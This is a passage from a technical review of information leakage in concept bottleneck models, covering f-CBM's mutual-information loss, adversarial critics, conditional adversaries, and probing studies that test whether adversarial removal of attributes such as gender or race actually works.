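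The usual remedy for leakage is to raise the weight on the concept loss. In Parisini and colleagues' soft CBMs, this reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero, and very large weights sometimes increased it again. CTL is a sensible training target because it predicted lost accuracy better than ICL did and needs only one estimate per concept. ICL needs one per pair of concepts, which is 6,216 estimates for 112 concepts.

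### A smooth estimate of mutual information

Gradient descent requires an estimate of I(Ĉⱼ;Y) that changes smoothly when the encoder changes a score. The simplest estimate divides the range of scores into bins and counts the examples in each. *Parallel mutual information estimation for inferring gene regulatory networks on GPUs* explains that this puts every value in exactly one bin. Moving a score from 0.971 to 0.972 therefore usually changes no count, so the gradient is zero, and the estimate jumps when a score crosses into another bin.

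Nearest-neighbour estimates, such as the one in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, have the same problem because they also rely on counts that usually stay the same when a score changes very slightly.

f-CBM uses kernel density estimation instead, which replaces each score sᵢ with a small bell curve and averages the curves:

p̂(s) = (1/n) · Σ K(s − sᵢ)

K is a bell curve whose standard deviation h is called the bandwidth. The same formula, applied only to the examples of one class, gives the density p̂(s|y) for that class. The mutual information is then approximately

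I(Ĉⱼ;Y) ≈ average of log₂ [p̂(sᵢ|yᵢ) / p̂(sᵢ)]

If every class has the same density, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. A small change in any score shifts its bell curve and slightly changes the densities, so the gradient can reach the encoder.

The bandwidth h determines how small a difference between scores the estimate can detect. The f-CBM paper cites David Scott's textbook on density estimation, whose rule for a single variable sets h to the standard deviation of the scores times n^(−1/5). If this rule is applied to 1,000 photographs from the four-bird example, where the "black wings" score is 0.99 for crows, 0.97 for ravens and near zero for the rest, the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.475, so h is 0.12. That is six times the difference between crows and ravens, and the estimate comes to 1.005 bits when the true value is 1.5. The estimate therefore misses almost all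 of the leak, which a label predictor can still use.

A separate bandwidth for each class avoids this. If the scores of 250 crows vary by only 0.005, the rule gives h = 0.0017, which is small enough to separate them from the ravens. But each class then needs enough examples for a stable density estimate. With 200 bird species and a batch of 128 photographs, many classes would have one photograph or none. An adversary doesn't need density estimates, but it does require a second network.

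### Why the loss squares the gap

The target I(Cⱼ;Y) depends only on the annotations, so training cannot change it. CTL ignores a score that falls short of this target, but the f-CBM loss squares the gap and so penalises it in both directions:

leakage loss for concept j = (I(Ĉⱼ;Y) − I(Cⱼ;Y))²

In the four-bird example, the true label for black wings has 1 bit of information about the species. Three possible scores compare as follows:

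| Score | I(Ĉⱼ;Y) | Gap | Clamped at zero | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates crows from ravens | 1.5 bits | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Matches the label exactly | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong at random 8% of the time | 0.6 bits | −0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

There is a good case for penalising the negative gap in the third row, because Parisini and colleagues interpret it as poor concept learning. A clamped loss has zero gradient there, so it cannot train the encoder to improve. Squaring the gap also removes the kink at zero.

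However, the encoder can close a negative gap either by predicting black wings more accurately or by keeping its mistakes and adding 0.4 bits that separate crows from ravens. Either change lowers the squared loss from 0.16 to 0, whereas a clamped loss would neither reward nor penalise the added leakage. Only the concept loss favours the more accurate predictions, and the task loss may favour the leakage.

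A squared penalty also becomes weak near its target, because halving the gap halves the slope. f-CBM counteracts this by dividing the leakage loss by its running average and multiplying it by the average task loss. If the leakage loss averages 0.01 and the task loss 0.5, the multiplier is 50, and it rises to 500 if the leakage average then falls to 0.001. f-CBM rescales the concept loss the same way, so all three terms stay comparable in size. The leakage term's weight starts at zero and reaches its full value only at the end of training, so that the encoder can learn the concepts first.

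### Results on news, articles and birds

f-CBM also replaces the usual linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN), which passes each score through a learned curve before adding up the contributions to each class. The reason for this change is Parisini and colleagues' finding that an encoder may store non-linear terms in its scores when the predictor cannot compute them.

They used four data sets:

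- AG News and DBpedia, which contain only text.
- N24News, with news abstracts and images. It has 195 concepts, and the task is to tell apart sports, music, food and technology.
- CUB, the bird photographs, with 112 concepts but only 15 of the 200 species. The developers added descriptions that they generated from each bird's attributes.

They compared f-CBM with an independently trained CBM, a label-free CBM, and CT-CBM, which selects concepts that are easy to detect and relevant to the task. During training, CT-CBM also has a side connection meant to absorb information that its concepts lack. Each cell below gives results for the independent CBM, CT-CBM and f-CBM, in that order. Concept error is the root-mean-square difference between scores and labels.

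| Data (size of CLIP) | Task accuracy (%) | Concept error | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (base) | 86.6 / 91.0 / 90.6 | 0.043 / 0.101 / 0.056 | 0.028 / 0.244 / 0.005 | 0.005 / 0.059 / 0.006 |
| DBpedia (base) | 97.3 / 99.3 / 99.2 | 0.045 / 0.184 / 0.069 | 0.027 / 0.448 / 0.003 | 0.004 / 0.191 / 0.002 |
| N24News (base) | 97.3 / 98.3 / 97.7 | 0.045 / 0.296 / 0.079 | 0.027 / 0.377 / 0.005 | 0.004 / 0.136 / 0.005 |
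| CUB (base) | 66.2 / 70.2 / 79.3 | 0.121 / 0.221 / 0.200 | 0.032 / 0.029 / 0.026 | 0.012 / 0.007 / 0.006 |
| CUB (large) | 72.3 / 77.8 / 85.3 | 0.081 / 0.201 / 0.273 | 0.025 / 0.065 / 0.045 | 0.006 / 0.012 / 0.010 |

On the news and DBpedia datasets, f-CBM has far less measured leakage than CT-CBM and loses at most 0.6 points of accuracy. The label-free CBM leaks about as much as CT-CBM on these datasets. Its concept errors are above 1.2 throughout, but this measure is unfair for that model because it is trained to match the pattern of the labels, not their size.

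On the birds, with the larger CLIP, the independent CBM has about half the leakage of f-CBM by both measures and less than a third of its concept error. This contradicts the paper's claim that f-CBM beats every competitor on leakage by a large margin on all data sets and with both sizes of CLIP. However, f-CBM's species accuracy is 13 percentage points higher. The KAN may account for that, or the concept scores may carry information about the species that CTL does not detect. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training several label predictors on the true concept labels, to find out how accurately the concepts alone can predict the label. Training a KAN this way would help separate the two explanations.

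Some numbers in the paper need checking. With the smaller CLIP, the independent CBM's four values are identical on DBpedia and N24News, which suggests a copying error. The developers also report that adding their loss and KAN to CT-CBM raised its accuracy on DBpedia by 8.7%, but the main table already lists CT-CBM at 99.3% on that dataset.

### The loss and the new predictor work together

To separate the effects of the two components, the developers varied them on N24News:

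| Change | Task accuracy | Concept error | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor to KAN | about 98.1% for both | 0.220 → 0.107 | 0.208 → 0.145 |
| Leakage loss added | 98.18% → 97.97% | 0.170 → 0.158 | 0.279 → 0.075 |

They conclude that the KAN relieves the pressure on the concept layer and that the loss then removes most of the remaining leak.

The averages of the two rows match almost exactly, so each row probably averages over both settings of the other component. If the full model in this experiment is the one in the main table, with a CTL of 0.005, one can work out the other three combinations:

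| Label predictor | CTL without the loss | CTL with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.271 | 0.145 |
| KAN | 0.285 | 0.005 |

On this reconstruction, the KAN reduced leakage only in combination with the loss, perhaps because the encoder still has to store non-linear terms when the predictor is linear. The same arithmetic suggests that the loss raised concept error from 0.203 to 0.237 with a linear predictor and lowered it from 0.135 to 0.079 with a KAN. Adding the leakage loss to an ordinary CBM should therefore help less than the headline figures imply.

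### Does ICL fall with CTL?

The developers expected a loss on CTL to also reduce leakage between concepts, and they report that it did. This is plausible because if the scores for two unrelated concepts both separate food articles from music articles, each score also helps predict the other, and removing the class information removes that connection.

The main results support this for models that leak heavily. f-CBM has lower CTL and ICL than CT-CBM on all four data sets with both sizes of CLIP, though the two models differ in more than the loss. The pattern is weaker when f-CBM is compared with the independent CBM. On AG News and N24News with the smaller CLIP, f-CBM's CTL is about four fifths lower, but its ICL is 0.001 higher. That increase is too small to matter much, but it means that ICL, which was already low, did not drop further in these two cases.

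Minimizing the leakage loss need not reduce ICL. Suppose two concept scores for a bird image both encode whether the background is sky or leaves, and the background is unrelated to the species. The scores share information that their labels lack, so ICL is positive. But this shared signal adds no information about the species to either score, so it doesn't change the leakage loss, and training against that loss gives the model no incentive to remove the signal.

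### Training and reporting the same measure

The low CTL figures show that gradient descent can reduce CTL with little loss of accuracy on the text and news data. They are weak evidence that the leak itself has gone, because training an encoder to lower CTL can push it to move information to where CTL does not register it. A model trained without CTL is under no such pressure. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by contrast, trains a set of CBMs with a penalty that makes their concept scores differ, and uses CTL and ICL to check whether this increased leakage. Mean CTL on held-out animal images was 0.157, against 0.184 for the baseline. Galliamov and colleagues also reported two metrics that neither of their losses contains, OIS and NIS.

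f-CBM's main evaluation has four measures. Task accuracy, concept error and CTL each correspond to a term in the loss, which leaves ICL as the only one that training did not target directly. The developers also plotted the scores for "athletic performance" on N24News. Early in training, the scores for technology, music and food articles formed separate groups, and later the groups nearly merged. But the concept error fell over the same period, and the plot shows one score at a time, as CTL does.

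The paper's most independent evidence comes from replacing predicted scores with correct values. On N24News, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as more concepts were corrected, while CT-CBM became less accurate. f-CBM therefore probably doesn't depend heavily on leaked information that the corrections destroy. However, a model can respond well to corrections and still leak, and the test covers only one data set, on which f-CBM was already 97.7% accurate.

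For the bird data, the reference point I(Cⱼ;Y) is itself uncertain, because the concept labels are similarity scores from a separately fine-tuned CLIP model. These labels are real numbers, so the label for black wings may also contain other information about the species. That would raise I(Cⱼ;Y) and let the model's concept score carry the same extra information without penalty.

### Many small leaks

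Espinosa Zarlenga also defines task leakage one concept at a time, so f-CBM follows common practice. But a loss of this kind does not penalize information that only a combination of scores reveals. In the parity example, two scores reveal the species only together, so the leakage loss is zero. This leakage would not help f-CBM much, because a single KAN layer adds up separate contributions from each score and cannot compute parity.

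A sum of many small signals is more dangerous, because such a layer adds up its inputs. Squaring the gap also lowers the penalty on this kind of leak. If an encoder divides a fixed amount of leaked information equally among n scores, each gap shrinks by a factor of n and each squared gap by n², so the total penalty falls by a factor of n.

In the earlier example, 112 slightly shifted scores each carry about 0.007 bits about a yes-or-no answer, and together they allow 85% accuracy. Their squared gaps add up to a penalty of about 0.006. A single score that allowed the same accuracy would carry 0.52 bits and incur a penalty of 0.27, nearly fifty times as much. The MCBM penalty was the same in both cases, but the f-CBM loss gives a smaller penalty to the leak spread across many scores, which is harder for a person to find.

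f-CBM's CTL of 0.005 on N24News is compatible with a leak like this. CTL is an average over 195 concepts, and 195 × 0.005 is 0.98, so if every score leaked different information, the total would be nearly the whole entropy of the task label. Much of the excess probably overlaps or is estimation error, and the single-score figures cannot settle how much. The two-probe estimate of Makonnen and colleagues or the LEAK score of Debole and colleagues would help here, because both test many scores together.

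## An adversary that reads the task label from the concept scores

A classifier that reads all the concept scores together can find leaks that a penalty on single scores misses. *Tackling Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a project page by Ahab Isaac, a doctoral student in statistics at University College London, uses such a classifier as an adversary. The adversary predicts the task label Y from the scores Ĉ, and training pushes the encoder to make it fail. Isaac preferred this to penalizing mutual information directly because estimators such as MINE, which uses a neural network, have high variance and give an unstable training signal.

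The CBM first trains in the usual way, and the critic enters late. It has the same structure and the same kind of loss as the label predictor. The critic then learns to lower its own loss, while the encoder and label predictor minimise

task loss + w·concept loss − λ·critic loss

where w is the weight on the concept loss (Koh and colleagues called it λ) and λ is now the weight on the critic.

Isaac claims that this brings CTL, the excess information that single scores carry about the task label, to near zero, with task accuracy competitive with ordinary leaky CBMs. The page has not been peer reviewed, names no data set and gives no figures. No paper, thesis or code with results seems to be public, so one can assess only the objective. "Near zero" is also hard to interpret without a number, because an ordinary CBM that Skirzyński and colleagues trained had a CTL of only 0.05.

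### Two classifiers with the same input and target

The critic is based on the idea that concept scores contain leaked information when a classifier predicts the task label more accurately from them than from the true concept labels. Isaac expects the encoder to remove this information from its scores until the critic is no more accurate than a classifier using the true concept labels.

But the label predictor, like the critic, takes the concept scores as input. Neither network receives the true concept labels, so comparing their losses cannot show whether the scores contain more information about the task than those labels do. With the same structure and enough training, the two networks should perform equally well regardless of how much information has leaked. A newly added critic will probably do worse than the trained label predictor, so the condition already holds before the encoder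 changes.

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) proves that, for a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary and the best possible predictor both output the true probabilities of their targets given the representation. In that work the two have different targets. Here the target is the same, so both networks output the probability of each species given Ĉ, and both have an average loss of H(Y|Ĉ). The encoder therefore minimises

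(1 − λ)·H(Y|Ĉ) + w·concept loss

The critic has only cancelled part of the task loss. The same fraction cancels even if both networks are too simple to reach H(Y|Ĉ), as long as they reach the best loss their shared structure allows.

The project page rewrites its objective in a way that hides this. It gives the task loss a weight of λ and the gap between the task and critic losses a weight of 1 − λ. This expands to the task loss minus (1 − λ) times the critic loss, which is not the original objective. The two weights should be swapped. With the correct weights, only the task loss remains once the gap has closed, with a weight of 1 − λ.

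### A heavier concept loss as the baseline

Dividing the encoder's objective by 1 − λ turns it into that of a plain CBM with a concept weight of w/(1 − λ). For w = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues used on the birds, the critic is equivalent to these weights:

| Critic weight λ | Equivalent concept weight in a plain CBM |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | no task loss reaches the encoder |

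The right comparison for a CBM with a critic is therefore a plain CBM that switches to the heavier concept weight when the critic would have been added. If CTL falls as much in the plain CBM, the critic has added only computing time. Isaac does not report this comparison.

Raising the concept weight did not remove all the leakage in the models of Parisini and colleagues, and a very high weight could also lower task accuracy. A fully trained critic with λ below 1 would probably have the same limits.

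Setting λ = 1, the end of that range, amounts to sequential training, in which only the concept labels train the encoder. Lockhart and colleagues point out that sequential training also leaks, as it did in the parity experiment on handwritten digits. Because the critic is added late, the encoder also starts with whatever leakage it learned during joint training. At λ = 1, only the concept loss can remove that information, and this loss barely changes between scores of 0.99 and 0.97.

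Isaac also found that the critic reduced ICL, the leakage between concepts, which the objective does not target. He attributes this, as the f-CBM paper does, to the critic removing task information that the scores shared. He expects some ICL to remain because it comes from the concept encoder. His explanation for the reduction is plausible, but a weaker task loss would have the same effect, since it also reduces the reward for putting the same information into many scores.

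### Critic weights above 1

Above λ = 1, the first term changes sign. Training then pushes the encoder to make the species harder to predict, which a heavier concept loss can't do. But the penalty applies to all information about the species, including what the concepts legitimately contain.

In the four-bird example, crows and ravens have black wings, but cardinals and blue jays do not. The table shows (1 − λ)·H(Y|Ĉ), in bits, for three possible "black wings" scores. Training favours the lowest value in each column.

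| Score | H(Y\|Ĉ) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also separates crows from ravens | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contains the concept only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| The same for every bird | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The leaky score has the lowest value at λ = 0.5, and the useless score has the lowest at λ = 2. The pure score never has the lowest value on its own, so the concept loss is needed to favor it. A score that is the same for every bird has a concept loss of 1 bit, which adds w to its total. At λ = 2, the pure score has a lower total than this constant score only if w is greater than 1.

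In this example, the pure score is optimal when λ is between 1 and 1 + w, where w is the concept weight. An adversary that targets the task label can therefore work in principle, but with w = 0.01, λ must lie between 1 and 1.01. A designer would first have to raise w a great deal, which might remove most of the leakage without the adversary.

### A critic that is weaker or slower

The cancellation depends on the critic being as good as the label predictor. If the critic is worse, the encoder can lower its total loss by making the information hard for the critic to extract, without removing it.

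Suppose that the data contain only crows and ravens, which have the same concept labels. The label predictor has a hidden layer and the critic is linear. The encoder can hide the species in a parity pattern across two scores, which a linear classifier cannot read. With λ = 0.5, the losses in bits are:

| What the scores reveal about crow or raven | Task loss | Critic loss | Task loss − 0.5·critic loss |
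|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A difference that both networks can read | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A parity pattern that only the label predictor can read | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The hidden leak has the lowest total, so the critic has made the leak harder to find without making it smaller. Isaac avoids this by giving both networks the same structure. A critic stronger than the label predictor instead penalises patterns that the label predictor cannot use. Below λ = 1, though, the encoder still gains from a leak that both networks can read.

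Giving the critic the same structure as the label predictor does not help if the critic adapts too slowly to changes in the encoder. Suppose the critic has learned that crows have a slightly higher wing score than ravens, and gives the right bird a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. If the encoder now swaps the two scores, the critic gives the right bird a probability of only 0.1, and its loss rises to 3.3 bits. The label predictor has to relearn the pattern too, but it trains together with the encoder and may adapt first. Until the critic adapts, its loss is high even though the scores reveal as much as before. Once it has adapted, the encoder can swap the scores back and raise the loss again. Training the critic for several steps after each change to the encoder reduces the benefit of swapping, but a high critic loss during training is still poor evidence that a leak has gone.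 A classifier trained afterwards on the frozen scores is a better test.

These failures could also produce the results that Isaac describes. If a model has high accuracy and a CTL near zero, its concept set may determine the task label, so that leakage would have done little to improve its predictions. Or the leaked information may be spread over many scores, where it barely affects CTL.

### Penalising only the advantage over the concept labels

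A critic should not penalise the encoder for species information that the concept labels already contain. One can arrange this with two adversaries. The first predicts the species from the true concept labels, and the second predicts it from the labels and the scores together. Training then adds a penalty on the second adversary's advantage:

γ·(loss from labels only − loss from labels and scores)

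If both adversaries are optimal, the difference is H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C), which is the definition of leakage that Ragkousis and Parbhoo use. For the four birds, with γ = 2 and all values in bits:

| Score | Loss from labels only | Loss from labels and score | Task loss | Task loss + 2·advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also separates crows from ravens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains the concept only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
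| The same for every bird | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The pure score now has the lowest total even without the concept loss. Destroying the information about black wings gains nothing, because the second adversary can read the true label anyway. As with the MCBM penalty, leaking raises the total if the weight is above 1 and the photographs determine the concepts. Unlike Isaac's λ, γ has no upper limit beyond which the penalty starts to remove the concepts.

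The labels-only adversary does not depend on the encoder, so one can train it once in advance, and it contributes no gradient to the encoder. The repair changes the encoder's gradient only by giving Isaac's critic the true concept labels as well as the scores. The labels-only adversary's loss is still useful because it marks the point at which no leak remains.

No published CBM seems to train against such a pair. Makonnen et al. and Debole et al. use pairs of classifiers only to measure leakage, and the conditional penalty of Almudévar et al. needs no adversary.

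The closest implementation comes from text classification. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted to find the part of a text that justifies a label, such as the sentences in a beer review that explain its rating for smell. Sentences about taste often predict that rating too, because beers that smell good tend to taste good. This correlation varies between brands, but the link between the description of the smell and its rating should not.

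They therefore trained a generator that selects part of the review and two predictors that read the selection. One predictor also receives the review's "environment", such as the brand. The generator minimises the loss of the predictor that doesn't receive the brand, plus a penalty on any amount by which the other predictor's loss is lower. If knowing the brand doesn't improve the prediction, the selected text supports the same prediction for every brand. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three-network design to toxic language detection.

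Chang and colleagues report that their method removes false correlations much better than selecting the words that best predict the label. This shows that the design can be trained, but not that it would remove leaked information from a concept layer. Their generator can only keep or delete words, whereas a CBM encoder can store extra information in the decimals of its scores.

The advantage can also be very small. Chang and colleagues give an example with a true cause and a misleading feature that each predict a yes-or-no label with 90% accuracy. In a second environment, the cause is present 60% of the time instead of 50%. The cause predicts the label as before, but the misleading feature is now right 92.6% of the time when it is present and 86.7% when it is absent. If the two environments are equally common, knowing the environment as well as the misleading feature lowers the remaining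 uncertainty about the label by only about 0.002 bits, from nearly half a bit. Two networks that each estimate their loss to within 0.01 bits could not reliably detect this difference, and a weak leak in a concept layer would be hard to detect for the same reason.

The encoder could still make the second adversary perform poorly by changing the concept scores faster than the adversary learns. Chang and colleagues allow a penalty that never falls below zero. In a CBM, this would limit the problem because making the second adversary worse than the first would not reduce the penalty further.

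*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) suggests training the encoder to push the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for every class, instead of raising the adversary's loss. The encoder then gains nothing by swapping the values for crows and ravens, because making the adversary confidently wrong is no better than leaving it confidently right. But if the adversary predicts the species, equal probabilities would require removing the wing colour too. A conditional version could instead push the second adversary's output towards that of the labels-only adversary, which would give crows and ravens 50% each and the other two birds 0%.

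Conditioning on the concept labels also makes the training penalty miss the same leaks that I(Y;Ĉ|C) misses. The encoder would receive almost no penalty on data like the bird photographs, where the concept labels nearly determine the species, and none for leaks unrelated to the species.

### Adversaries that read gender

An adversary is easier to justify when its target is something the model does not need to predict. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) used one to reduce gender bias. The task was to recognise which of 200 actions a person is performing in 20,792 photographs from ImSitu, a collection labelled by activity and participant. The language model GPT-3 generated the concepts, mostly objects and places, and the image-text model CLIP scored each photograph for them.

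The adversary predicts gender from the model's action predictions, and the final layer is trained to recognise the action while making the adversary fail. Because gender is not the task label, the adversary's loss does not simply cancel the task loss.

To measure "bias amplification", Tong and colleagues tested how well gender can be predicted from the model's answers. They repeated the test with the true actions, after replacing some at random until their F1 score matched the model's, and subtracted the second result from the first. The "sparse" CBM has few non-zero weights in its final layer. The "top-k" CBM keeps only the k highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero.

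| Model | Accuracy without → with adversary | Bias amplification without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on CLIP features | 44.10% → 42.83% | 8.68% → 7.21% |
| Sparse CBM | 41.51% → 40.06% | 8.19% → 6.87% |
| Top-k CBM | 43.35% → 42.69% | 7.84% → 6.29% |

The paper's headline result is a 28% reduction in bias amplification. That figure compares the top-k CBM with an adversary to the ordinary network without one, so it includes the effect of switching models. The adversary alone reduced bias amplification by 20% in the top-k CBM, 16% in the sparse CBM and 17% in the ordinary network, so it worked about as well without a concept layer.

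It also left the leak in place. CLIP's weights do not change during this training, so the concept scores contain the same information about gender as before, and only the final layer's use of them changes. This may be enough for fairer predictions, but that information is still available to anyone who reads the scores or trains another classifier on them.

Another experiment by Tong and colleagues shows how widely that information is spread. They trained a CBM to predict gender, and its most important concepts included obvious clues, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". Removing biased concepts and retraining the model did not make it fairer, apparently because it learned to predict gender from the remaining scores. Setting the 50 most biased concepts to zero in the finished model lowered bias amplification, but only by 0.5 percentage points.

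Information about the action was similarly spread across many concepts. For one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the answer, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. With only the 25 largest, the model answered "cooking" instead of "frying".

The adversary also has a milder form of the problem with Isaac's critic. Some actions in ImSitu mostly show men and others mostly show women, so even perfect predictions would reveal something about gender. Guessing the more common gender for each action is right about 62% of the time. The measure of bias amplification subtracts this baseline, but the adversary does not, so it also discourages correct answers for actions with a strong gender imbalance. Giving the adversary the true action as a second input, and penalising only what the model's answer reveals about gender beyond what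 the action already does, would bring the penalty closer to the measure.

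## What fresh classifiers recover after adversarial removal

A fresh probe, which is a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's outputs, is a better test than the adversary's own loss. No published study seems to have run this test on a concept layer trained against an adversary, but researchers have run it many times on text, faces and sensor recordings.

### An adversary at 50% and a probe at 63%

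Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets while trying to hide the author's race, gender or age. Each network learned either to tell positive from negative tweets or to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user. The race labels were predicted from an author's location and words, so they mostly separated African-American from Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing was right 50% of the time on every task and attribute.

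The encoder was a recurrent network that read a tweet word by word and output a vector. The label predictor and the adversary, each with one hidden layer, both took this vector as input. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passed the vector on unchanged but multiplied the gradient by −λ on its way back. The same training step therefore made the adversary better at predicting race and changed the encoder to make that prediction worse.

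The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same structure as the adversary on the same tweets.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
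| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information, but much less than its own accuracy suggested. The fresh classifier's accuracy of 63.1% means the representation still held at least 0.05 bits of information about race, compared with at least 0.14 bits without the adversary.

The information was still present even in the tweets the encoder trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where the probes were right 58% to 64% of the time. The leak therefore can't be explained only by the encoder failing to remove the information from new tweets.

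They also tried to strengthen the adversary:

- A larger hidden layer helped in some cases and hurt in others. With 8,000 units instead of 300, the recovery of gender fell from 58.5% to 55.4%, but that of age rose from 57.3% to 59.8%.
- A higher λ gave mixed results, and at λ = 5 the sentiment model no longer learned its task.
- Five adversaries with different random starts lowered the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the main task did not train at all.
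- Resetting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start or adding layers brought no improvement.

The lowest recovery in any configuration was 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 53.2% for age. Recovery was higher when the attribute correlated with the task. When one group supplied 80% of one sentiment class and the other supplied 20%, a probe recovered race 60.6% of the time after standard adversarial training, and larger adversaries raised this to 64–69%.

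### The same probe on other people's text

A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the probes had detected. They repeated the gender and age experiments and applied the trained probes to other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts.

After adversarial training, the probes recovered age with 53.5% accuracy and gender with 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, written by people who were not in the training data. On the other collections, accuracy was mostly between 48% and 51%. The clearest exception was age on blogs, at 55.1%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes relied on patterns specific to one sample, and that these patterns would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

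But the probes for encoders trained without an adversary also failed to transfer. Age recovery fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the adversary worked, and Barrett and colleagues say it doesn't settle whether adversarial training is a good way to remove bias.

It also doesn't show that the encoder's output for a blog contains no information about its author's age. A transferred probe can fail even when the information is there, as happened with Skirzyński and colleagues' robot drawings. Training a new probe on the blogs would have settled the question.

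Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg had recovered race 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets they had not used in the adversarial training, compared with 56.0% on their original test data. Their finding about race therefore holds for new tweets from the same collection, but their findings about gender and age may not extend far beyond the sample.

### Fresh probes can miss information too

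Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, ran similar tests on seven data sets. One of their models classified photographs of places as indoor or outdoor, and they used an adversary to try to hide which of 365 kinds of scene each photograph showed. A fresh probe identified the scene 31.0% of the time without the adversary and 12.6% of the time with it. Guessing would be right 1.4% of the time.

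They then showed that this probe had missed some information. They trained one network to recognise scenes from the original photographs and another to translate the censored representation into the first network's internal features. A classifier using the translated features was right 19.7% of the time. Translation cannot add information about a photograph, so the additional information must already have been in the censored representation. The first probe, which had the same structure as the adversary, had not learned to extract it.

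Raising the adversary's weight did not reliably help. On two data sets, it reduced accuracy on the main task but lowered recovery of the hidden attribute only slightly or not at all. On two others, it made the attribute easier to recover.

Song and Shmatikov also tested an information-bottleneck objective that penalises the information a representation retains about the input and the hidden attribute. On the scenes, it lowered recovery to 2.3% and reduced main-task accuracy by 1.6 points. On a face-identification task, however, main-task accuracy fell from 77% to 30%, and a probe still correctly classified whether two faces came from the same photograph 82% of the time, compared with 68.5% for guessing.

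### Why removal can fail when the feature helps with the task

In most real data, the unwanted feature correlates with the task label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that adversarial removal can then fail even under favourable conditions. Their running example is a model that should predict a person's profession without using gender.

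In the assumed setup, a fixed encoder already represents profession and gender separately, with some features depending on profession and others on gender. A linear classifier can identify everyone's profession correctly from the profession features alone. For the people closest to its boundary, however, the gender features also separate the professions.

A classifier will then tend to use gender although it doesn't need to. When a flat boundary can separate the data, training on standard losses tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. Suppose most people have a profession feature of +1 or −1 and a gender feature with the same value. For a few people, the two features have opposite signs and the profession feature is +4 or −4. A classifier that uses only profession has a margin of 1. One that weights both features equally also classifies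 everyone correctly, but its margin is (1 + 1)/√2, or 1.41.

Suppose we add an adversary that predicts gender, and a new layer passes only one number to both classifiers. The adversary's boundary is at zero, so it can use only the number's sign. If the layer passes on the sum of the two features instead of the profession feature alone, the sign stays the same for everyone in the example, so the adversary's accuracy doesn't change, even though the number now also depends on the gender feature.

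Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, there is always a contaminated encoder that has a larger margin on the main task than the clean one and gives the adversary the same accuracy. If gender and profession agree on the hardest examples, and the gender features there help the main classifier more than they help the adversary, the contaminated encoder also has the lower combined loss, so adversarial training favors it.

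The proof covers only linear classifiers on a fixed representation, and a more flexible adversary could use the size of the number as well as its sign. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without these restrictions, using a language model that they fine-tuned. They measured how much worse a classifier does than a clean one on examples that break the correlation between task and unwanted feature:

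spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean classifier|

If the clean classifier is right on 80% of such examples and the model on 60%, the score is 0.25. In a task about contradictions between sentences, where the unwanted feature was the presence of words such as "never", the adversary lowered this score but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on two sets of tweets. Adversarial training also made a classifier that had not used the unwanted feature start using it.

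Kumar and colleagues also criticise Elazar and Goldberg's test. If gender and profession match for 80% of people, a representation that contains only profession still lets a probe predict gender with 80% accuracy, so accuracy above 50% does not prove that removal failed. Elazar and Goldberg largely avoided this problem by balancing their data. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a model may not use everything a probe can recover. Their spuriousness score measures how much the model uses the information rather than whether it is present.

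### Retests from 2025 and 2026

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested a wider range of removal methods with stricter probes. They used separate data for finding the part of a representation that holds a feature, training the probe, and testing it. One of their five methods, LEACE, removes a feature with a single linear projection. It guarantees that linear probes trained on the data used to compute the projection recover nothing.

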